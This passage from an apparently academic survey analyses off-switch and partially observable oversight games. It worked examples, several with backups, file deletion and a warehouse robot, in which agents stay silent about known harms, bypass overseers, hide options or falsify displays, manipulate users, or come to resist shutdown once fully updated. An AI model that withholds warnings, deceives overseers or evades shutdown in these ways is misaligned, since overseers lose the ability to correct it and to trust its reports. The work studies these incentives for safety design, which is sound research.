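The agent stops the harmful task and tells nobody. Compared with its best silent option, its incentive to inform is −0.01 in both cases. Any agent that knows $u$ and can stop the task itself also does worse by reporting, since it gets $\max(u,0)$ with or without the overseer and a report only subtracts its cost. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for deferring: if messages have a cost and the agent is certain of the human's utility, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalise messages to the agent.

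In the example, the quiet fix gives the overseer a slightly higher payoff than a warning would. But the overseer doesn't learn that these transfers destroy backups, and another team may run the same transfer next week without the agent's help. The agent would have a reason to report the problem if its payoff included that later transfer, but not if it counted only today's task.

The agent also has a reason to report if the overseer can do something the agent can't. Suppose only the overseer can copy the backups to a safe place, which turns a harmful transfer into a safe one worth 5. Reporting a known harm is then worth 4.99, and cancelling the transfer is worth 0. If the agent could copy the backups itself, it would do so without reporting and get 5. A more capable agent may therefore have fewer reasons to report.

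The overseer may also know something that the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent discovers that the transfer will destroy the backups, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the company no longer needs them. The transfer is worth 5 if the backups are obsolete and −10 if they aren't. Running it is worth −5.5 on average, cancelling it is worth 0, and telling the overseer about the backups is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.01 = 1.49. Asking for permission without mentioning the backups wouldn't work, because an overseer who knew only the usual odds would approve. So the agent has to report what it knows to benefit from the overseer's knowledge.

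Designers could also forbid the agent to stop tasks itself, which would bring back the incentives of about 2 and 10.

### A bonus for running the task

The agent and the overseer must have the same payoff, or nearly the same. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus $b$ whenever the task runs, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. If the agent knows that the task is harmful, it gets $b - 10$ by letting the task run and 0 if either it or the overseer stops the task. When $b$ exceeds 10, the agent stays silent and lets the harm happen.

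The threshold is the same if the agent decides in advance. An alarm is worth $0.8(5+b)$ and letting every task run is worth $2+b$, so the alarm is worth $0.2(10-b)$ more. At $b = 12$, the agent's incentive to inform is −0.4 in advance and −2 once it knows of the harm.

More generally, the agent conceals any harm smaller than its bonus unless the overseer could help the agent. With a bonus of 3, it would stop a transfer that loses the overseer 10 but say nothing about one that loses them 2. An overseer who saw it stop the serious cases might conclude that it fully shared their goals.

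A bonus doesn't lead the agent to stay silent if the overseer repairs the task instead of stopping it. If the overseer responds to every warning by copying the backups, the transfer still runs, so a report is worth $5+b$. Silence is worth the larger of $b-10$ and 0. The agent therefore gains at least 5 by reporting, however large its bonus, before the deduction for making the report.

### Doubting the overseer's judgement

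Even without a bonus, an agent might expect the overseer to make the wrong decision. Neth returns to the assistant who is 90% confident that Alice will like the hotel. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ her answer doesn't reflect her real preference, because the assistant mishears her or because she lies or deceives herself. Asking is then worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, compared with 40 for booking at once. If $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking.

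This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers must do what Alice says, whereas one that only learns her answer can still choose either option. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, but the assistant would then book the hotel whatever she said.

The same reasoning applies to reports. Suppose the agent thinks the backups are almost certainly obsolete, so that a transfer that destroys them is worth 4, but gives a probability $p$ to the overseer losing 10. If the overseer decides perfectly once they know about the backups, a report gains the agent $10p$, ignoring its cost. If they make the wrong decision 5% of the time, it gains

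$$10p \times 0.95 - 4(1-p) \times 0.05 = 9.7p - 0.2.$$

The agent therefore stays silent if $p$ is below about 2%.

An agent might doubt an overseer's choices even when the overseer makes no errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that people who have to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different occasions, which looks like error to the agent. Neth adds that some agents may avoid even free information because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes, work with imprecise probabilities, or are unsure that they will update their beliefs correctly. The last reason is plausible because exact updating is computationally intractable.

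One reply is that an agent *should* sometimes override a person who is making a mistake. Neth accepts this for an agent with reasonable initial beliefs about human preferences. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying those preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. A second reply is that the agent might rarely fail to defer. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough to doubt that failures would be rare.

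These answers seem right as criticisms of a guarantee that the agent will defer, but a weaker claim may still hold. Benavoli and colleagues argue only that if the human makes mistakes, the agent will defer only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned a person's utility from 30 noisy preferences. Agents that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while those that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

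### Being wrong about the overseer's values

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the right possibilities. Carey describes a game in which one action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and another is worth 1. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent values the first action at $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty agent is unsure about $\theta$, but it expects either 2 or 54 from the first action, and both are more than 1. Nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice, and if $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50.

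Giving this agent the option of shutting down doesn't help, because it expects more value from continuing. The human does better with an agent hard-coded to obey a shutdown order, as long as the agent can't avoid receiving the order. Carey argues that a shutdown button should work even when the designers have made a serious mistake elsewhere, whereas the theorem for the off-switch game assumes they haven't made one.

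In the warning example, such an agent might assign zero probability to the backups mattering. If past overseers pressed the button nine times in ten when they heard about lost backups, the agent would attribute this to human error. It would then expect a report to reduce the transfer's value from 4 to 0.4, so its incentive to inform would be −3.6.

An agent could also leave the backups out of its model of human values. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model is missing features of the human's values obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. A missing feature also affects reports, because an agent that doesn't represent backups as something people value has no reason to think their destruction is worth mentioning.

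The paper suggests that a robot can detect missing features by checking how well its model accounts for the human's first orders, and become more obedient if it finds any. Carey objects that this check can fail too. If the robot mistakes a good action and a bad one for each other, it will seem to predict the human perfectly and then keep choosing the bad one.

Even an agent that does consider the right possibility may be too confident to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the next block must go at the side, while for the other it can go at the side or on top. If the person places it at the side, and the robot assumes they are acting as if they were working alone, its belief in the right shape rises from $b_0$ to at most

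$$\frac{2b_0}{1+b_0}.$$

This stays below one half if $b_0$ is below one third. The robot then completes the wrong shape whatever move the person makes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Their solution makes it easier for the person to inform the robot but gives the robot no new reason to inform the person.

### Fully updated deference

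An agent that learns what people value will eventually have little left to learn from them. This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

Suppose an agent is unsure which of three utility functions is right, but believes that people's behaviour reveals the answer. It might accept shutdown because it thinks people know better. But it may expect to do better still by watching them until it has worked out the answer, and then pursuing that goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in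 their model, which treats the overseer's decision as the only source of information about $u$. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Defenders of the approach reply that if the right utility function is among those the agent considers, and the agent has learned accurately, then it is right to conclude that continuing is better. On this view, the real problem is getting the initial beliefs right. That seems fair, but it still leaves the off switch inadequate as a safeguard, because people need the switch most when those beliefs are wrong.

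Keeping the agent permanently uncertain isn't a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

The incentive to inform also fades as the agent learns. With a perfectly rational overseer, the agent that thought the backups were obsolete gained $10p$ from a report. If reporting reduces its utility by 0.01, it stops reporting once $p$ falls below 0.001, whether or not its confidence is justified. The overseer loses almost nothing from this silence if the agent is right, but loses 10 without a chance to prevent it if the agent is wrong.

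*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other goals, so that even a mistaken agent would obey it. But the priority applies only once the overseer has given the instruction, so it gives the agent no reason to mention the backups beforehand.

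## Off-switch games in which the agent knows things the overseer does not

Garber and colleagues drop the original off-switch game's assumption that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. In their version, the agent and the overseer still share a payoff, but each may know something the other doesn't. This is usually the case when an agent has inspected a database or a piece of code that the overseer hasn't.

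### The game and its main example

A Partially Observable Off-Switch Game starts with a state $S$ drawn at random from a known probability distribution. The agent and the overseer each receive a private observation that may depend on $S$, and then have the same moves as in the original game. Both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't. Garber and colleagues look for *optimal policy pairs*, each made up of a rule for the agent and a rule for the overseer that together give the highest expected payoff.

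The main example in "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" is the File Deletion Game, in which the overseer wants to delete some files with the agent's help. The overseer's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the overseer knows which. The agent has code for deleting the files. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

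| Overseer's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the overseer has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they press the button. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so they allow it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking, which gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses only 1 on version 2.0. It defers when it has modern code, because running that code on the wrong version could crash the computer. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible without messages. The agent therefore bypasses a perfectly rational overseer half the time, even though the two have the same goal.

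If the agent can also tell the overseer which kind of code it has, the overseer knows everything relevant and allows the code only when it matches the system. The expected payoff then rises by 1/4, to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues don't calculate this effect for this game, but it follows from the table.

All of that value comes from the legacy-code case. An agent with legacy code expects (3 − 1)/2 = 1 from running it silently and 3/2 = 1.5 from reporting it and deferring, so its incentive to inform is +0.5. With modern code the incentive is 0, because the overseer makes the same decisions with or without the message.

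The message also removes the agent's reason to bypass the overseer. Without the message, an overseer asked about legacy code would block the code on the system where it works and allow it on the system where it fails.

### What information and messages are worth

An observation is *redundant* if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation reveals. If the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always defers. If the overseer's are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent never defers (Proposition 4.3).

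The warning example belongs to the second case because the overseer knows only the odds of harm, which the agent also knows, so the quiet fix works there. But in the File Deletion Game, the agent needs the overseer's knowledge of the operating system, and it gets the full benefit of that knowledge only by sharing its own.

More information never lowers the best joint payoff. By Theorem 4.7, one arrangement of observations does at least as well as another in every such game exactly when it is at least as informative. Roughly, this means that adding noise to its observations could reproduce those of the other arrangement. The noise may depend on a shared random signal, but it must otherwise affect each player's observation separately, because noise that mixed the two could tell one player what the other had seen. The theorem is a two-player counterpart of Good's result about free information.

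Giving the agent and the overseer a larger set of possible messages also never lowers their best joint payoff, because they can ignore the extra ones. Garber and colleagues model messages as *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one has no direct effect on the payoff. After seeing their observations, the two players each send one message at the same time, then play as before. The result is Theorem 5.5 in the AAAI version and 5.4 in the full version, where the later results on messages are also numbered one lower.

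If the agent has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can report everything it sees, and in some optimal policy pair it always defers. But if the overseer can report everything it sees, then in some optimal policy pair the agent never defers (Corollary 5.7). When both can report everything, optimal pairs of both kinds exist.

Full communication therefore lets the agent inform the overseer but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the File Deletion Game, the overseer could tell the agent which version they have, and the agent could then run matching code on its own. The payoff is again 2, so a message from the agent would add nothing, and if sending one reduced the payoff by 0.01, the agent would stay silent. An overseer who answers all of an agent's questions in advance may learn less about what the agent has found.

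### Better information, less deference

Since an agent can always defer to an overseer who knows everything it knows, one might expect it to defer more as the overseer learns more. Proposition 4.9 shows that it may defer less. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant of the File Deletion Game that has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

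| Overseer's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so they press the button. If it is 2, they let the code run. The agent does best by always deferring, and the expected payoff is 1.

Now suppose the overseer sees the whole number. They still press the button on version 1.0 but allow the code on version 1.1, where it is worth +1/2 on average. For type A code, both decisions are wrong. Deferring with type A code is then worth (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while running it at once is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. The agent therefore runs type A code without asking and defers only with type B. The overseer's extra information raises the joint payoff to 4/3 but leaves them with less control.

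The overseer's extra knowledge leads a silent agent to bypass them, but it gives an agent with a message channel a reason to report, an effect the paper doesn't consider. When the overseer sees only the first digit, a message about the code type is worth nothing, because they would press the button for both types on version 1.0 or 1.1. When they see the whole number, the message lets them allow exactly the four combinations with a positive payoff. This raises the expected payoff from 4/3 to 10/6 = 5/3, so the message is worth 1/3.

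Giving the agent more messages can also reduce deference if there are still too few for everything it sees (Proposition 5.8). In the full version of the paper, Garber and colleagues give a family of examples in which the agent makes one of three observations and the overseer makes one of four. The table below shows one of these with all twelve combinations equally likely, the payoffs scaled down and one entry changed:

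| Overseer's observation | Agent sees $A_1$ | Agent sees $A_2$ | Agent sees $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| $B_2$ | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| $B_3$ | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| $B_4$ | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the agent always defers and the overseer allows the action only on $B_4$, for an expected payoff of 30/12 = 2.5. With two messages, the agent uses them to distinguish $A_1$ from $A_2$, where a mistake loses 10. On $A_3$ it acts without asking, because it can lose at most 1. The expected payoff is 39.5/12, or about 3.29. With three messages, the agent reports everything and again always defers, for an expected payoff of about 3.46.

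The changed entry is the +1.5, which corresponds to +1 in the original. With +1, an agent with two messages would do as well by always deferring and using the same message for $A_2$ and $A_3$ as it would by bypassing. Raising the entry to +1.5 makes bypassing strictly better, so the proposition still holds.

If this pattern holds in practice, an agent that can send its overseer only limited information would report only the facts on which the overseer's mistakes would be worst, and handle smaller matters alone. This is sensible as long as the agent is right about which matters are small.

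Restricting the agent's information can reduce deference too. In one example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in someone's code, which helps novices but can harm experts. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it defers unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it defers only when there are few (Proposition 4.11). Giving the overseer fewer messages can also make the agent defer less (Proposition 5.9).

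Garber and colleagues explain these results in terms of which combinations the two players can single out for action. New information lets the players distinguish cases they previously had to treat alike. The best way to divide the cases may then require the agent to defer more or less often, so neither informing people nor restricting the agent reliably increases deference.

### Deferring as a message

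An agent's decision to defer can itself convey information. In the best play of the File Deletion Game without messages, the agent defers only when it has modern code. An overseer who knows this can infer from any deferral that the code is modern, though in this game the inference doesn't change the overseer's decision.

What the overseer infers from a deferral does matter in another example from the full version. The agent and the overseer each privately see a number, 1 or 2, and the action is worth +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In optimal play, the agent acts at once if it sees a 1 and defers if it sees a 2. The overseer can then infer from a deferral that the agent saw a 2, and allows the action only if their own number is 1, which gives an expected payoff of 3/4. An overseer who drew no inference would always allow the action, since it is worth +1/2 on average, and the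 expected payoff would be 1/2. If the agent could state its number, the expected payoff would be 1, so inference from deferral provides half the gain that an explicit message would.

The agent in the warning example could use the same method by running safe tasks without asking and deferring only on harmful ones. An overseer who understood this would press the button whenever the agent deferred, but one who didn't would see a routine task worth +2 on average and approve it.

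*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses this kind of misunderstanding. The agent can go ahead or ask, but it can't quietly fix the problem by cancelling the task itself. In the main example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Retrieving an item from the shelf is worth −840 if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they expect 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve a request. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even though it shares the operator's payoff.

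An operator who understood a request as a sign of danger would stop the retrieval. The robot isn't certain that this operator minds a toppled shelf, but asking is worthwhile if it puts the probability above 100/840, or about 12%. At a probability of 50%, requests that the operator understands improve the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Tong describes the cases in which the operator misunderstands the request as a "slab" of avoidable harm.

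An overseer who draws no inference from a request, and can intervene at no cost, stops the action only if their prior probability of harm is above

$$q^* = \frac{f_L}{f_L - f_H},$$

where $f_L$ is the action's value when it is safe and $f_H$ its value when it is harmful. The threshold is about 0.34 in the warehouse and 5/15 = 1/3 in the warning example, where the probability of harm is only 0.2. If the agent in the warning example can't stop the task, its incentive to ask about a known harm is therefore just minus the cost of asking. With an overseer who reads requests as warnings, the incentive is 10 minus that cost. The agent has the same goal and the same knowledge in both cases.

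A plain sentence about the backups would be clearer than a bare request, but the overseer still has to believe it. The agent gains nothing by sending messages that the overseer ignores, and the overseer is right to ignore messages that carry no information. Two players with the same goal can therefore be stuck in this pattern, because neither gains by changing alone. Optimal policy pairs rule this out by definition, because they are the best pairs available.

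Tong shows that over repeated rounds the overseer can learn either from the outcomes of the agent's actions or from its requests. In the model, the overseer takes account of a request only from the following round. Asking every time is then better than never asking if the probability that the overseer minds the harm exceeds $b^*/\gamma$, where $b^*$ is the one-round threshold (12% in the warehouse) and $\gamma$ measures how much the players value the next round relative to the current one.

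Tong doesn't compare asking with learning from outcomes, but the comparison is simple to work out for the warehouse example. Even the mildest result of a hazardous retrieval, a normal pick followed by instability, raises the operator's estimate of the danger from 0.30 to 0.46, which is above the threshold. Since one retrieval is enough to teach the operator, the robot gains nothing by first making a request that they will ignore. An early request would be more useful if the evidence of harm built up slowly. In either case, the harmful action happens at least once, so a company that lost its backups would learn of the danger too late.

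### Withholding from an overseer with the same goal

Garber and colleagues also study an overseer who decides only from their own observation, ignoring anything the agent's behaviour or messages might reveal. They argue that this realistically models limited human reasoning, citing experiments in which players who can't coordinate beforehand think only one or two steps ahead about each other. Such an overseer's rule is also easy to compute, whereas no efficient general method is known for finding an optimal pair of rules for the agent and overseer. Even deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete.

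With this kind of overseer, more information for the agent still never lowers the best payoff, but more information for the overseer can (Proposition 6.3). The proof uses six equally likely combinations, with the agent seeing the column:

| Condition | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the overseer sees the exact condition, they allow the action only in condition 1. The agent's best response is to defer every time, and the expected payoff is 2/6 = 1/3. If the overseer can tell only whether the condition is 3, they allow the action in conditions 1 and 2, where it is worth +1/4 on average. The agent then defers on type A and stops type B itself, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

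An agent that controlled the overseer's display would therefore hide the difference between conditions 1 and 2. Its incentive to reveal the difference is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, even though it shares the overseer's payoff. The agent gains by hiding the difference only because the overseer ignores the type. An overseer who also took account of the type could reach 4/6 = 2/3, which is better than either arrangement.

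Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the same problem in a broader class of games, where an agent helps a human and only the human knows their own preferences. An action *interferes with observations* if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. They prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere if both sides play optimally (Theorem 4.2).

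Emmons and colleagues give an example of openness in which an agent installs software on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The overseer then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without logs, the expected payoff from running it is −0.5, so the overseer doesn't run it. With logs, the overseer runs it only after a successful installation, and the expected payoff is 0.5. The agent therefore turns logging on, even though the logs may reveal its failure. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human feedback, where earlier work found that an agent can have an incentive to hide error messages to get better ratings.

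An agent with private information may need to interfere with what the overseer sees if it has no other way to share that information. Suppose the overseer is choosing from a list of available program versions. The agent knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system but can't send a message. It hides the incompatible ones, so the overseer picks a version that works. In some games, every optimal policy pair requires the agent to hide something in this way (Proposition 4.4). A free message channel with enough capacity removes the need (Theorem 4.5).

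If the overseer knows that the agent removes only incompatible versions, they also learn something from the shortened list that they couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a definition of interference that applies to the agent's whole policy instead of a single action. Under that definition, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference (Theorem 4.7 of their paper). They also avoid the word "deception", because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. Real overseers seldom know an agent's policy that well, and if they take the list at face value, the agent has simply withheld the other versions from them.

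The agent may also interfere to learn what a person wants. In another example, someone is choosing between two machines with ordinary processors. The agent must later choose for them between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, without knowing which they prefer. It alters the display so that one of the current machines appears to have graphics processors, then watches which one they pick. This goes beyond withholding information, because the display is false. The person could signal their preference through an agreed code, such as picking the machine on the left, but people usually just choose what looks best. A channel from the agent to the person doesn't remove this motive to interfere, but a two-way channel does, because the person can then state their preference (Theorem 5.3).

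Human error provides another motive, even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues use the *Boltzmann* model, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the option's expected value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse is worth 0, and the better is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The agent can show them a full manual with the exact values or a summary that shows only which setting is better.

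At $\beta = 1$, the summary gives an expected payoff of about 3.93 and the manual about 3.86. With the manual, the person makes mistakes slightly less often when the stakes are high but much more often when they are low. An agent that wanted the person to choose well would therefore leave out the exact values.

In the warning example, this motive doesn't lead the agent to withhold the warning. A free and reliable warning raises the expected payoff at every positive $\beta$, from about 1.76 to 3.97 at $\beta = 1$. The warning changes the right decision from continuing to stopping, whereas the command's exact values never change which setting is better.

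Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that the person could see and one that only the agent might see. The agent could hide products from the person. When the agent had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding some. When the person chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the person.

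Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when the agent can send messages about its private information. Reading messages takes people time and effort, and people and agents may not always understand each other.

### From optimal play to trained agents

These theorems describe optimal joint play, and a trained agent may not play that way. Garber and colleagues point out that their results apply to any learning method that finds optimal policies, but that other methods may produce different behaviour. Their counterexamples prove that better information can reduce deference, but they leave open how often such cases would arise naturally.

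Training against real people would also tend to teach an agent to respond to what those people do, rather than to play its half of an optimal pair. If they read reports and act on them, the agent benefits from reporting. If they approve routine requests without thinking, the agent is closer to Tong's robot, and the result that it can always report everything and defer offers little reassurance. The models with less attentive overseers are therefore probably a better guide to the incentives that training would create.

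Garber and colleagues assume that human feedback is free. If it isn't, the agent may stop reporting what it knows before it stops deferring. In the File Deletion Game, reporting legacy code and waiting for an answer gains the agent 0.5 over running the code silently. If answering takes overseer time worth more than 0.5, the agent runs the legacy code without asking. With modern code, it still defers until that time is worth 2.5.

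They also assume a single round. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models repeated interaction, in which the agent chooses each round whether to act or ask. But as Tong notes, neither side in that model has private information, so the agent has nothing to report. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and extends its analysis beyond one round.

The assumption of a common payoff matters most for reporting. Suppose training has given the agent a bonus $b$ whenever the code runs. With legacy code, it expects $1 + b$ from running the code silently and $1.5 + b/2$ from reporting it and deferring, so its incentive to inform is $0.5 - b/2$, which is negative for any bonus above 1. With modern code, the agent continues to defer until the bonus exceeds 5. For any bonus between 1 and 5, the overseer would still receive requests about modern code and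 might take them as evidence that the agent always asks.

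## Requiring that the overseer be vigilant

A shared payoff doesn't protect an overseer who approves routine requests without thinking, as the warehouse robot's operator did. Carey and Everitt therefore put a condition on the overseer's decision as well as the agent's. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it shuts down when the button is pressed, leaves the overseer vigilant, and can be shut down without harm. The definition concerns the agent's behaviour and its effects, not its motives, so an agent that meets it with one overseer may fail it with another.

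### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In their model, $H=0$ is a press and $S=0$ means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. $U$ is the overseer's utility, and $U_{S=0}$ is what it would be if the agent shut down. The overseer decides on the basis of $pa^H$, which is everything they can observe at the time. A policy $\pi$ is *obedient* if

$$P^\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1.$$

This means that the agent would certainly shut down if anything led the overseer to press the button, even in situations where they never press it. A weaker version requires this only when the overseer does press the button.

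The overseer is *vigilant* if

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

A vigilant overseer presses the shutdown button whenever shutdown is better in expectation given the information they have, and may also press it when shutdown isn't better. These expectations depend on the agent's actual policy, not on what the overseer believes about it. The agent *ensures vigilance* if the overseer is vigilant with probability 1.

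The agent is *cautious* if

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0,$$

where 0 is a neutral outcome for the overseer. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, the database agent might delete the old records before it had copied them, so that even a vigilant overseer would let it finish.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the overseer a non-negative expected utility (Proposition 6). The proof divides the situations the overseer might face into two groups. If shutdown looks better, a vigilant overseer presses and an obedient agent shuts down, so the overseer gets the shutdown utility. If it doesn't look better, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as shutdown. Averaging over both groups gives

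$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0,$$

where the second inequality is caution. This guarantees that the overseer does no worse than the neutral outcome, but they might have done much better with more information.

### Overseers who change their minds

An agent can serve the overseer well without being under their control. In the paper's running example, a user is equally likely to value talking to a chatbot at +1 or −1. The chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It keeps talking exactly when the user wants it to, so the user's expected value is 1/2, the same as with an honest and obedient chatbot. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them −1, whereas shutdown would give them 0.

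A *non-obstructive* policy avoids this problem. The definition uses a set of possible changes to the overseer's utility function and to how they decide whether to press. A policy is non-obstructive for that set if, after any of the changes, the overseer would still do at least as well as they would with shutdown. Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

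One direction follows from the proof of Proposition 6. The agent's obedience doesn't depend on the overseer's values, and the overseer is assumed to stay vigilant after the change, so the first inequality still holds. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change that makes any failure of vigilance or obedience disastrous. If the overseer sometimes fails to press when they should, the new utility function assigns a huge loss to continuing in those cases. If the agent would ignore some press, the new overseer makes that press and suffers a huge loss when the agent disobeys.

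The theorem doesn't require the agent to inform anyone. Suppose the agent in the warning example says nothing, and the overseer comes to value a harmful task at −30 instead of −10. They now expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 from letting a task run, so if they remain vigilant they stop every task and get 0. The silent agent is non-obstructive because shutdown would also give them 0. With a warning, they would stop only the harmful tasks and expect 4.

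### Assuming vigilance and imposing it

Carey and Everitt also give conditions under which the indifference methods produce instructable agents. Proposition 16 covers utility indifference, but establishes only the weaker form of obedience, and Proposition 17 covers causal indifference. Both assume that the policies favoured by indifference leave the overseer vigilant, and their proofs show that a large enough penalty for ignoring a press then makes the agent obey. The proofs don't show that indifference gives the agent any reason to keep the overseer vigilant. The assumption can fail, as in Example 25, where both kinds of agent manipulate the overseer for a tiny gain.

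Their own algorithm, *constrained optimisation*, imposes vigilance directly. Let $C=0$ when the overseer is vigilant and $C=1$ when they aren't. The agent then maximises the expected value of some utility function $R$ for its task, subject to three constraints:

$$P^\pi(C=0)=1, \qquad P^\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0))=1, \qquad \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]\geq 0.$$

If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one (Proposition 19), because the constraints restate the definition of shutdown instructability. The algorithm doesn't compensate the agent for being stopped, so the neutral agent again gets 0 for a stopped task and informs the overseer only if the constraints require it or make it worthwhile.

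### Withholding from a vigilant overseer

Carey and Everitt claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The warning example seems to contradict this. Suppose the agent never reports anything, obeys every press, and can always be shut down for a payoff of 0. The uninformed overseer correctly expects +2 from each task, so they are vigilant even though they never press. The agent therefore meets all three conditions, but every harmful task still goes ahead.

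Constrained optimisation therefore leaves the neutral agent with the same reason to withhold a warning as it had with no correction at all.

A lie can pass the test too. Suppose the agent announces before every transfer that the backups are safe. Because the announcement never varies, it carries no information, and the correct expectation is still +2. The overseer may believe the agent and expect +5, but they are still right not to press.

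The constraint does rule out some selective silence. Suppose the agent proves to the overseer that some of the safe tasks are safe and says nothing about the rest. If it proves this for more than half of the safe tasks, the chance of harm after silence rises above 1/3, and a vigilant overseer must press. The constraint therefore forbids this policy when the overseer would miss the pattern and let the agent proceed after silence. But the agent can satisfy the constraint by saying nothing about *any* task, which leaves the overseer less informed than before.

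Carey and Everitt might mean only that the agent can't lead the overseer to continue when the overseer's information favours a press. On that reading the claim is true, but it follows directly from the definition of vigilance. They also acknowledge that an instructable agent may manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Withholding information can pass for the same reason, because the safe transfers add 4 to the overseer's expected utility and the harmful ones subtract only 2.

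A stricter condition, which they don't propose, would require the overseer to press whenever shutdown is better given the *agent's* information. The silent agent would fail this condition if it knew which transfers were harmful. However, it could satisfy the condition by never checking the backups. It expects 10 if it doesn't check, and 8 if it checks and has to report what it finds.

### When the overseer would press by default

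The agent's incentives change if harm is more likely. If the probability of harm is 0.5, an uninformed overseer expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.5 from letting the task run, so a vigilant overseer stops every task. A silent agent then gets nothing. If the agent installs an honest alarm, the overseer lets the safe half of the tasks run and the agent expects 5. Its incentive to inform is +5, because it must now inform the overseer to get permission.

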